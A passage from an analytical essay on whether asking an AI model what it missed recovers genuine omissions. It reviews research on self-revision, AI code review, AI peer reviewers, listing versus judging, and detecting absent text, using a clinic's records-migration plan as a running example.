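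So the model's main problem may have been that it didn't know the standard. A person who had written a sensible essay might also struggle to guess all ten items on a marking scheme they hadn't seen. The practical result is the same for someone who only asks "what have you missed?", but the remedy is different. The clinic manager wouldn't have to find the gap in the plan, and might only need to give the model a guide to what such plans should contain.

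But the checklist sometimes contained answers as well as standards. For a biology question about which of eight groupings of species correctly illustrate a type of mimicry, camouflage or warning signal, one checklist item gives the correct groupings as 1, 4 and 8. Lee and colleagues turn failed items into instructions, so a model that failed this one would be told what to write. Other items reveal much less. One for a statistics problem requires a specific counterexample for each statement the response calls false. The 98.4% therefore partly measures how well Claude Opus 4.1 copies or follows instructions, and nobody has separated the items that contain answers from the rest.

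The same difficulty affects any attempt to tell whether a model forgot an item or never knew it. Experiments with planted omissions avoid the difficulty by removing a known item from a complete answer.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether partial help makes a model check the rest of its answer more carefully. They disclosed half of the checklist items for each problem and hid the other half. Models fixed the disclosed items but still missed much of what was hidden, even with several examples of what the examiner wanted. Because the models were revising in this condition, the result is strong evidence that the unaided results weren't simply due to models not trying to revise. A manager who asks about allergies should expect a good answer about allergies, but shouldn't assume that the model has also checked for other gaps.

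Even exact feedback doesn't always get a model to fix its mistake. *Seq@K* (2026) describes a task in which GPT-5.2 had to refuse a request and state the user's gender as the reason. It refused, but cited the user's netball team instead. After feedback, it reworded the refusal but kept the same reason, and it failed on all five attempts. In coding tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to its previous attempt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never resubmitted the same code.

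### Gains that the headline score hides

An answer that satisfies seven of ten items scores zero on RefineBench's headline measure. If revision adds two of the three missing items, the answer still scores zero, although it would help the reader more. Someone who defends asking the model again could fairly object that this strict score hides useful improvements.

Lee and colleagues also report the average share of checklist items that each model satisfied, and these figures support the objection for some models. GPT-5 rose from 53.4% to 58.6%, a gain of about half an item per answer on a ten-item checklist. Claude Opus 4.1 barely changed, from 64.5% to 64.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 72.5% to 71.4% even though its headline score rose, so more of its answers became complete but others must have lost items.

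Reasoning models did better than others on this measure. All 13 models without built-in reasoning satisfied fewer items after revision; GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 67.9% to 64.2%. Of the 21 reasoning models, 12 improved, eight got worse and one stayed about the same. The improvements were mostly small, but the older finding that unaided revision usually makes answers worse no longer holds for the better models.

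These averages may also understate how many omissions the models found. The models rewrote their answers in full, so they could drop good material while adding more. An answer that gained two items and lost two would show no change. Someone who kept the first answer and appended the new material would avoid that loss. But RefineBench's checklists measure something close to recall and barely measure precision. They contain few penalties for padding, so an answer could have gained a lot of filler without its score falling.

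Law is the clearest exception to the poor unaided results. Without feedback, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points in law and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. A bar exam essay question describes a dispute, and the candidate must spot every legal issue it raises, so it resembles the clinic's plan much more than a mathematics problem does. The law checklists are also the longest, averaging more than 13 items, so a first answer has more to miss.

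These gains deserve some caution. If the figures use the headline score, they amount to about 11 more complete answers for Claude and seven for Gemini, out of 142 law questions. GPT-5 revised poorly in law and well in mathematics, the reverse of Claude and Gemini. With 11 domains and 34 models, a few good results would appear by chance. Still, one would expect asking again to work in law, and Lee and colleagues warn that their results don't prove models incapable of revising unaided. A different prompt or a larger token allowance might change the outcome.

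### A warning sign that models don't use

A model's internal state may indicate that something is wrong even when the model doesn't fix it. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, looked for such a sign in small Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models solving mathematics problems. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They paused a model partway through a solution and had it ask a question about its own working.
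2. A probe, which is a small network trained for the purpose, read the model's hidden state (the internal numbers from which it computes its next word) before and after the question. From these, it predicted how likely the model was to solve the problem.
3. A second model, usually a copy of the first, answered the question.
4. The first model rewrote the uncertain step with that answer in view.

The probe made its prediction before the second model had answered, so any signal came from asking the question. It was reasonably accurate, with a Brier score (the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened) of between 0.157 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.121 for the largest. Perfect predictions would score 0, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25. Beating 0.25 is easy here, because these models solve most of the easier problems and a constant optimistic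 guess would also do it. But the probe did better with the hidden states from before and after the question than with either alone, which suggests that asking the question revealed something.

Acting on the question was much less successful. In their most selective version, Luo and colleagues intervened only when the probe and an outside model that scores reasoning steps both indicated a problem. They intervened on 539 attempts, 51.4% of which had been wrong. The interventions gained the equivalent of about 21 correct answers on the wrong attempts and lost about 19 on the right ones, raising accuracy on those attempts by 0.22 percentage points.

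The intervention reduced accuracy most, by 13.8 points, when all five of the model's original samples were right. Luo and colleagues suggest that a question implies doubt, which the model treats as feedback it should act on. "What have you missed?" implies similar doubt because it presupposes an omission.

The experiment differs from a follow-up question in important ways. The models were small, the problems were mathematical, and the question came in the middle of a solution instead of after a finished answer. The experiment also shows that outside help needs good timing. When Luo and colleagues had a model eight times larger answer the smallest model's questions at fixed intervals, the results were worse than when the small model answered its own. The larger model's answers helped only when the outside scorer chose when to interrupt, and then only slightly.

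## The view that the additions are suggestions to be checked

A person could accept everything the sceptics found and still ask the follow-up question, because they might be able to tell real omissions from plausible extras even if the model can't. On this view, the value of asking depends on how many of the additions are real omissions, how useful those are, and how much effort it takes to check each addition.

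### When a list is worth checking

Asking pays when:

share of additions that are genuine × value of a genuine one > cost of checking one addition

Suppose a model adds 12 items, two of them are genuine omissions, and each item takes five minutes to check. Checking the whole list takes an hour, or 30 minutes per omission found, so asking was worthwhile if finding an omission is worth more than half an hour of the person's time. The clinic's six additions included one clear omission, so at five minutes each, checking them would also take 30 minutes per omission. Finding a missing allergy check is worth that time, but finding a missing reminder to update the clinic's letterhead is not.

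The share of additions that are real omissions varies a lot between tasks, as it did between the medications and the disease codes in Gero and colleagues' experiments. If the first answer was complete, the share is zero, so it matters how often models add items to complete answers.

The additions also differ in how much time and money they take to check. The clinic manager could dismiss the remark about hospitals in seconds, but might have to phone the software vendor about automatic import and pay a specialist to compare the diagnosis names. Most of the effort therefore goes into checking items that sound right rather than obvious filler.

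The condition assumes that the person always reaches the right verdict. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuller version for OpenAI's automated code reviewer. It takes the expected benefit of a comment and subtracts both the effort of checking it and the probability that it is wrong multiplied by the damage a false alarm does. If the claim about automatic import is false, believing it could harm the clinic far more than spending five minutes checking it.

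### Useful items that the reference set lacks

Counting genuine additions against a reference set misses any that its writers forgot. To measure this, Lezcano Airaldi, Romera and Maalej (2026), in *How Well Can AI Generate Backlogs from App Mockups?*, gave GPT-4o pictures of app screens from seven projects and had it write each project's backlog, the list of work a software team plans to do. A backlog contains epics (broad features), user stories (what a user wants to do) and tasks (pieces of work for a developer). The researchers used the team's own backlog as the reference set and labelled the model's unmatched items false positives. They then asked each team whether it would keep each false positive, keep it with changes, or discard it.

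Three teams at a software company kept or adapted between 20% and 26% of the unmatched tasks on average, depending on the prompt. Four student teams kept between 7% and 14%. For epics and user stories, the averages ranged from 2% to 11%. So an item missing from a reference set isn't necessarily filler, even when the people judging it wrote the set. But a developer at the company would have had to check four or five unmatched tasks to find one worth keeping.

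A useful item isn't necessarily an omission either. One student team wrote a single scenario covering joining an event, confirming attendance and uploading a photo. The model split this into three items, and the team found all three useful. When several items matched the same entry, the researchers counted only the most complete one as a match and the rest as false positives. Some of the "useful false positives" therefore restated work already in the backlog.

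Lezcano Airaldi and colleagues propose a measure called revised recall, which gives credit for these items:

(matched items + credit for useful extras) ÷ (items in the reference set + credit for useful extras)

An extra item counts as 1 if the team would keep it unchanged and 0.5 if the team would keep it with changes. Suppose a model matches six of ten reference items, and the team keeps two extras as they are and two with changes. The extras add 3 to both the matches and the total, so recall rises from 6 out of 10, or 60%, to 9 out of 13, or 69%.

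Discarded items don't affect revised recall, so a model can raise its score by producing more items. The published scores also seem too high. In one company project, recall for tasks rose from 47% to 85%. The precision reported for the same prompt implies about 250 unmatched tasks for every 100 in the team's backlog, and the team would have had to keep nearly all of them to reach 85%. If it had kept 26%, the score would have been at most 68%. The share of items that teams kept is better evidence than the revised scores, although the teams judged the items in sessions of about 20 minutes and might have changed their minds once they started work.

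### Thorough criticism and invented criticism

A reviewer that lists more possible problems will usually find more real ones and invent more false ones. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI studied this trade-off in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) using CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and then rated critiques of it without knowing who or what had written them. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

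Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques of each answer and choosing the one with the best combination of predicted quality and length. Giving length a bigger bonus produced more complete critiques with more false claims. The researchers did not know which setting was best for their purposes. No setting is best for everyone, because the choice depends on how much harm a missed bug would do and how much the reviewer's time is worth.

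McAleese and colleagues also tested having people check the model's suggestions. They gave CriticGPT's comments to contractors, who could delete or edit them and add their own. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added new ones. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. They still contained more of these than critiques by contractors working alone, so the contractors missed some of the model's mistakes.

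In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a person had already rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. This resembles asking a follow-up question about an answer that looks complete. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating, which means checking about four reports for each serious problem. Without a critique, a second person rated such answers as poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% covers only the answers in which it reported a problem.

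OpenAI later decided that CriticGPT wasn't suitable for everyday use. For its successor, Trębacz and colleagues accepted missing some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because they expected developers to stop using a reviewer that raised too many. They also found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run the code than when it saw only the proposed change. This supports the sceptics' point about external feedback.

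Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the successor's comments. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a similar tool that tries to verify each bug before reporting it and ranks the bugs by severity. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. That suggests a low rate of false claims, but an engineer who leaves a finding unmarked hasn't necessarily confirmed it.

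### What developers do with the comments

Acceptance rates vary too much between studies for one figure to represent the share of suggestions that are genuine. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 AI review comments on open-source projects. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) used developers' replies to a tool called CodeRabbit and found that they rejected 56.3% of its reviews. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), which covered several tools, reports that developers changed their code after 60% of valid comments by people, but after 0.9% to 19.2% of valid comments by AI.

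These studies measured different actions: closing a discussion, replying to a review and editing the code. None of these actions establishes that the problem was real. Alenezi (2026) adds in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* that closing a discussion doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem.

Developers' reasons for rejecting comments are more informative. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 112, the developer explained that the code was intentional, and in 67 the suggestion was wrong. In another 114, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it resolved. Of the rejections of CodeRabbit's comments, 43.3% were due to false positives and 23.7% to intended trade-offs.

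Intended trade-offs, like the clinic's customised workflows, depend on information the model wasn't given. The person who made the trade-off can dismiss a comment about it almost at once. This favours the middle view, at least when the person checking the additions knows the project well.

### When experts judge each item

The best evidence on how many AI criticisms are genuine comes from scientific peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models, each limited to five criticisms per paper. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether a correct one was significant, then whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence. The table gives averages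 across papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models made more false criticisms than the best human reviewers, but a larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests. About 26% of the models' criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised. Of those, 81.8% were correct and 48.1% passed all three tests. If the researchers had used the human reviews as a reference set, they would have counted all of these new criticisms as filler.

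The scientists in the study spent 469 hours checking criticisms, or about seven minutes per judgment, counting a criticism twice if two scientists judged it. At that rate, finding one significant, well-supported criticism that the human reviewers had missed would take about 15 minutes. Many authors would gladly spend that long before submitting a paper.

A follow-up question would probably do worse. The models had the full paper, often its code, and a web search tool, whereas the clinic manager's model had only the conversation. The limit of five criticisms also encouraged the models to choose their best ones, and "what have you missed?" sets no limit. Even specialists found importance hard to judge, and two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AAAI-26 conference in which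 participants found AI reviews useful but complained of technical errors, excessive length and difficulty distinguishing major issues from minor ones.

### Whether people really check

This view assumes that someone checks the additions carefully. One objection is that people get tired of checking and then either ignore all the additions or accept any that sound plausible.

The usual example of fatigue comes from medicine. Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts and other warnings, according to research cited in *Project Hermes* (2026). They may have been right to override many of them, so the figure doesn't prove that they missed anything important. But a person who has dismissed nine useless items in a row will probably read the tenth less carefully.

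Software developers say they check AI review comments, but they also worry about whether they check enough. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company. Of those asked how they respond to AI review comments, 89% said they had checked whether comments were valid or relevant, and only 4% said they mostly ignored them. Yet at least half the time, 46% worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI, and 28% found AI feedback difficult or time-consuming to verify. One developer described colleagues introducing new problems by changing their code to follow a comment that made sense only superficially.

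People may overestimate how carefully they check, and a survey can't measure how often they accept a false comment. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists controlled studies of fatigue and automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) as future work.

The behavioural evidence is mixed. CriticGPT's contractors deleted many of its comments, which is evidence against blind acceptance, but they were paid to review code. Research cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) found that developers accept AI suggestions easily at first but eventually keep only 52% of them. That suggests people catch bad suggestions, though sometimes only after adopting them. In the 2025 study of code changes, the least experienced developers acted on AI comments at five times the rate of the most experienced. They may have had more to fix, but if they were also less able to recognise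 a bad comment, the result is worrying for the clinic manager, who is planning a first migration.

A tired person could ask another model to do the checking. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li et al., 2026) tested this with code review comments, some valid and others plausible but wrong. The best general-purpose model tested, GLM-5.3, accepted 98.7% of the valid comments but caught only 20.8% of the invalid ones. At those rates, a filter applied to the invented list of 12 additions would keep both omissions and remove about two of the ten fillers, reducing the time spent per omission from 30 minutes to 25. A model that the researchers trained for the task caught 37.7% of the invalid comments, which would reduce the time to about 20 minutes. Most of the invalid comments were valid ones that the researchers had altered, for instance by reversing their meaning, so the rates might differ for mistakes that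 models make naturally. The models also judged only whether a comment was technically correct, so a similar filter would let through additions that are true but irrelevant, such as the remark about hospitals.

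## Does the model know what it left out?

Filtering can remove filler, but it can't supply a missing item that nobody has named. A follow-up question recovers a missing item only if the model can produce it. Otherwise, the model can only offer filler. Recognising an item is a different ability from producing it, just as someone can fail to recall an actor's name but recognise it immediately on hearing it.

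### Judging one item and listing them all

Chen and colleagues tested both abilities on the same material. They gave models 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one condition, the model had to list every word that fit the rule. In the other, it saw one word at a time and answered yes or no.

Suppose a prompt asks a model to list every word with a double letter from a set that includes *kettle*, *thunder*, *mirror*, *planet* and *yellow*. The model might list *kettle* and *yellow* but leave out *mirror*, yet answer correctly when asked whether *mirror* contains a double letter. The word and the rule were both in the prompt, so the model had everything it needed to include *mirror*. The reference set is also beyond dispute, because a computer can work it out.

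Chen and colleagues tested models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on 240 of these problems and scored the results with F1. They also asked the three smaller models to write the rule as a short Python function, which they then ran on the words.

| | Judging each word | Listing the words | Writing the rule as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.599 | 0.259 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.657 | 0.405 | 0.978 |
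| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.761 | 0.475 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.769 | 0.483 | not tested |

Larger models made better lists, but the gap between judging and listing was the same for the 72B and 14B models. The gap also remained when judging was easy. With whole numbers and rules such as "divisible by 3", the 72B model judged almost perfectly but scored only 0.79 when listing.

The near-perfect code shows that the models understood the rules. Even the smallest model could state exactly which words belonged on a list, but it then got most of the list wrong. The prompt contained the rule, though, so the model only had to translate it into Python.

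Chen and colleagues tested a version of the 7B model without chat-assistant training to check whether that training had taught the models to keep their lists short. This version scored no better. It listed 8.5 words on average when only 4.9 were correct, and its lists were still incomplete, so telling it to write more would probably have added filler.

### Checking every item in turn

These scores come from models that answered without reasoning first, which Chen and colleagues describe as the usual way of generating answer keys and similar lists. When they let GPT-5.1 reason, its listing score rose from 0.67 to 0.98, and the gap between judging and listing fell from 0.26 to 0.01. Claude Opus 4.8's gap was already small, and reasoning cut it from 0.08 to about 0.04.

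This is probably because reasoning lets a model apply the rule to each word before it writes the list. A model that starts listing immediately has to choose the next word and decide when to stop, and it never labels the words it skips as fitting the rule or not.

Another of their experiments supports this. Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B gave a yes or no for all 15 words in a single reply. Its verdicts scored 0.71, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary list and 0.72 for judging the words in separate prompts. Having to give a verdict on every word removed nearly all of the gap between the list and the separate prompts. The 7B model improved only from 0.41 to 0.47, and did better when it judged the words separately.

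A model writing software tests can't go through items in turn, because it has no set of candidates and no check to apply to each. It must work out from a description what a correct program would do, then choose cases that distinguish correct programs from faulty ones. Chen and colleagues compared how well models' test suites sorted programs with how well the same models sorted them by direct judgment. With reasoning, the gap between the two fell from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8. It rose from 0.31 to 0.44 for GPT-5.1, but with only 80 problems, the result is too uncertain to show that reasoning widened the gap.

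The tests were often wrong because they required too much. In one example, a program had to separate groups of parentheses, and the description didn't mention malformed input. Qwen2.5-14B wrote a test that required an error for such input, so the test rejected a correct program. Invented requirements are a damaging kind of filler because they look thorough. Chen and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may have led GPT-5.1 to invent more requirements.

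The clinic's plan is more like the software tests than the word lists, since nobody has written down every step it might include. If the manager pasted in the fields from the old records system, it would be better to ask about each field in turn whether the plan covers it, because if asked to list the uncovered fields, the model could skip some without checking them.

### Pooling several answers

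If a model judges items better than it lists them, it might recover what it left out by listing several times and judging the combined results. Chen and colleagues had each model produce ten lists with some random variation, merged them, and asked the same model whether each candidate belonged. They predicted that this would close the gap, but it didn't.

A caption in the paper calls this the word-list task, but it was almost certainly the task of finding synonyms in WordNet. The accompanying discussion cites the models' scores for judging synonyms, and the precision of the single lists is close to that in the main synonym experiment. Pooling also recovered far more on the word-list task than it did here.

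In one of the synonym problems, the model has to list every word that can mean "something that serves as a model or a basis for making copies". WordNet's answers are *archetype*, *original* and *pilot*. Qwen2.5-14B listed *archetype* and *original*, omitted *pilot*, and added *copy*, *prototype* and several others. The table gives recall, then precision, for the three larger models.

| | One list | Ten lists pooled | Pool after filtering |
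|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34%, 19% | 55%, 10% | 49%, 16% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40%, 14% | 52%, 6% | 39%, 17% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42%, 12% | 49%, 4.5% | 44%, 9% |

Ten lists still missed about half of the synonyms, and filtering removed some correct ones along with the filler. The models had judged candidates well when researchers supplied the incorrect ones. They did much worse with candidates they had produced themselves, presumably because the wrong answers a model produces are mostly ones it already rates as plausible. Someone who asks a model to check its own additions faces the same problem.

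The result is a little more encouraging than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the prediction failed. Someone willing to check suggestions might prefer the 7B model's filtered pool to its single list, because the pool's recall was 15 points higher and its precision 3 points lower. Precision was also probably higher than measured, because WordNet is incomplete.

The 55% figure isn't a firm upper limit either. In the main synonym experiment, the 72B model found 58% of the synonyms with one list, more than it found here with ten. Some difference between the two experiments must have lowered recall here.

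Pooling worked much better on the word lists, where every missing item was in the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B's recall rose from 54% with one list to 84% with sixteen. This is further reason to suspect that when a source text is present, repeating the original request would produce some of the same gain as asking what was missed.

### Facts that models store but don't produce

A model has to draw on its training for synonyms, and for most of what a follow-up question could add to the clinic's plan. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail to give such facts because they never stored them or because they can't retrieve them.

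Researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the passage leading up to the fact and had it supply the rest. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage, in both directions. For example, they asked where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. This gap would look smaller to someone asking a single question, because a model counted as having stored a fact if it passed either of two tests, but counted as knowing it only if it answered all four recall questions.

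Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from Wikipedia's less popular pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones, but it recalled only 63% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. If knowledge about planning follows the same pattern, a follow-up question will mostly bring back common advice. The model will have more trouble recalling unusual requirements, which the manager is also less likely to think of.

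Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't always help. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the candidates and used a probe to predict from the model's hidden state whether each candidate was right. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

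To measure knowledge of a question, they paired each right answer with each wrong one and calculated:

(pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The model's own probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, and the probe did so in all eight. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

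On average, the probe's score was 40% higher than the best score based on the models' outputs. The difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma, so it may not hold for much larger models.

Some knowledge that looks hidden is easier to reach. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that always answered yes but leaned more strongly towards yes when yes was correct. Moving the cut-off for a yes raised its accuracy to 81%. A misplaced cut-off can't explain the Volvo result, because moving it doesn't change the order in which a model ranks the answers. But this case is a reason to doubt claims of hidden knowledge that rest only on a model's yes-or-no answers.

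Stored knowledge is of little use to the person asking if the model never produces the right item. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%, but it reached 32% when they added the correct answer wherever it was missing. A checklist helps in the same way because it names the item, so the model only has to recognise it. This may partly explain why models improved so much on RefineBench once they saw the checklist.

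### How one fact leads to another

Reasoning brings out some of the facts that models can't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40–65% of these facts when reasoning models had stored them, but no more than about 20% when they hadn't. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that can answer with or without reasoning, sampling up to 100 answers each way. Even with 100 attempts, the models found more correct answers when they reasoned.

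This is surprising, since most of the questions had no steps to work through. Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on one set of questions was 20.6% without reasoning and 26.2% when the researchers replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length.

The rest seems to come from recalling related facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but got the answer right when it reasoned through the kings in order. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model the facts it had recalled, except any that revealed the answer, and it was right again. Meaningless text of similar length didn't help.

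A follow-up question could work in the same way, because the model can read its first answer when it looks for more. A plan that mentions copying names and addresses might lead the model to recall allergies, much as the earlier kings led to the tenth. This is the best available explanation of how a question with no new information could recover something from a model's training, but it is a conjecture because the study didn't test follow-up questions. A model that reasoned before giving its first answer may already have gained much of the benefit.

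Recalling related facts can also mislead a model if some of them are false. On the same set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly in 41% of attempts when every fact it had recalled was correct, and in 26% when it had invented at least one. Part of that difference arises because hard questions lead to both more inventions and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when comparing attempts at the same question. A false statement in a first answer might therefore lead to false additions later.

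Models don't necessarily recall facts as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't do their best reasoning by default when recalling facts. Telling them to think step by step improves their recall, though they don't need this instruction for mathematics or coding. The study also found that further training could improve recall.

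### How much a model has left to list

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) estimated how many items a model could still add to a list. They asked nine models for theorems and diseases thousands of times, removed any names that reference sources didn't confirm, and counted how often each remaining name came up. Ecologists estimate the number of undiscovered species in a similar way. The more species they have seen only once, the more there probably are left to find.

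In 3,000 lists of 50 diseases, ChatGPT-4o named 589 different ones. Li and colleagues estimated that it could name 1,096, so it had shown:

589 ÷ 1,096 = 54%

For other models, the share of diseases ranged from 23% for Llama 3 70B to 100% for Qwen2.5-7B. Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express 20–50% of the knowledge they hold, but 21 of the paper's 36 estimates for theorems and diseases are above 50%.

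The estimated total for diseases includes names that would appear only if someone requested another 300,000 lists. The model can name a disease that comes up once in 300,000 lists, but no follow-up question will reliably elicit it.

The same logic suggests a rough test of whether asking again is worthwhile. The manager could give the model the original request in several new conversations and compare the plans. If each plan contains sound steps missing from all the others, asking again will probably produce more. If the same sound steps keep recurring, another request will mostly add filler. The manager has to discard bad steps before counting, as Li and colleagues did, because a model can keep generating new bad ones indefinitely.

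### Which omissions a question could recover

Omissions are easiest to recover when the missing item is in the prompt and the model can check each candidate against a clear rule. In the word-list task, reasoning eliminated almost all such omissions, so a follow-up question may find few in answers from a current model that reasons first.

Among items that come from training, the medication and allergy check is a good candidate for surfacing when the manager asks what is missing. It is standard advice, so a model has very likely stored it, and many details in a plan for moving patient records could prompt the model to produce it. The advice to match diagnosis names is harder to surface. A model may have stored it and still never mention it, however many times the manager asks, unless a person or a document raises the subject.

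Questioning a model or having it reason further cannot surface a fact it was never given, such as whether a particular clinic has customised its workflows.

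## Can a model notice that something is absent?

A model that could produce a missing item still has to notice that the answer needs it. A model that adds six items to every plan will sometimes add the right one without noticing that it was missing. Counting useful additions can't distinguish this from real detection, so researchers remove an item from a complete answer and check whether a reviewer restores it. They also give the reviewer complete answers as controls and measure how often it reports a gap in them, which is the false-alarm rate.

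### Comparing a text with its original

The simplest test gives the model both the original and a copy with parts removed. *AbsenceBench* did this with 14 models, using poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes from GitHub. It removed about a tenth of the lines or numbers and asked for exactly what was missing. For poems, the model played the role of helping a student recite from memory, and the student asked, "What lines did I miss?"

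A short program could find every gap by comparing the two versions, but the models of the time often missed some, as their F1 scores show.

| | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% | 42.0% |

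Models found extra text much more easily than missing text. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the documents instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. The comparison is a little unfair, because a line from Harry Potter stands out in a poem even without the original.

The researchers suspected that the cause was attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text. Attention compares a query with a "key" for each word or part of a word, and a deleted line has no key to match. To test this, they marked each deletion with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%.

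The result fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because a marker also shows where each gap is and how many there are, which would help a person just as much. Markers aren't a practical remedy, since anyone who could mark the gaps in a plan would already know where they were.

Two of the benchmark's smaller findings are discouraging for follow-up questions. Models scored lower when fewer lines were missing, so a nearly complete answer may be the hardest kind to check. Part of this drop could come from how the score is calculated. A model that finds every missing line but also lists one wrong line scores 98% if 20 lines were missing and 80% if two were. Models also did worse on poems when the instructions came after the texts, which is where a follow-up question always comes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 78.8% to 66.1%.

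Newer models have nearly solved two of the three tasks. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) had AI agents rebuild the benchmark from the published paper and run it on Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. On code changes, it scored 44.7% with one rebuilt version and 23.4% with another. Both versions were meant to be the same test, so some of the difficulty with code may come from how the test is set up.

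Current models can also recognise when nothing is wrong. In *What Counts as a Mistake?* (2026), models marked mistakes in transcripts of people reciting the Quran from memory. Six runs, including one by GPT-6 Astra and one by Claude Opus 5, each covered 233 passages that contained no mistakes. They raised three false alarms in total across 1,398 checks (0.2%). The mistakes in the other passages included substituted words as well as omissions, so the task doesn't only test whether models notice absence. The models also worked inside coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code, and may have used a program to compare the texts.

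Unlike a recitation, an answer to an open question has no fixed text to compare it with. *AbsenceBench* warns that its test may overestimate how well models would do without the original text, and that solving it wouldn't prove that a model can handle omissions in general.

### Reviewing a list without the original

Chen and colleagues compared how well models judge and list items, and also had models review answer keys for 240 WordNet synonym problems. Each key came in three versions: complete, with two wrong words added, and with two valid words removed. The reviewer saw the problem and one version of the key, with no original to compare it against, and had to criticise the key and name any words to remove or add.

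| | Wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Words removed per complete key | Words added per complete key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The 7B model caught wrong words seven times as often as it restored missing ones. A tendency to avoid adding words can't explain the gap, because the model added about one word to every key that needed none. When it added a word, it usually chose the wrong one.

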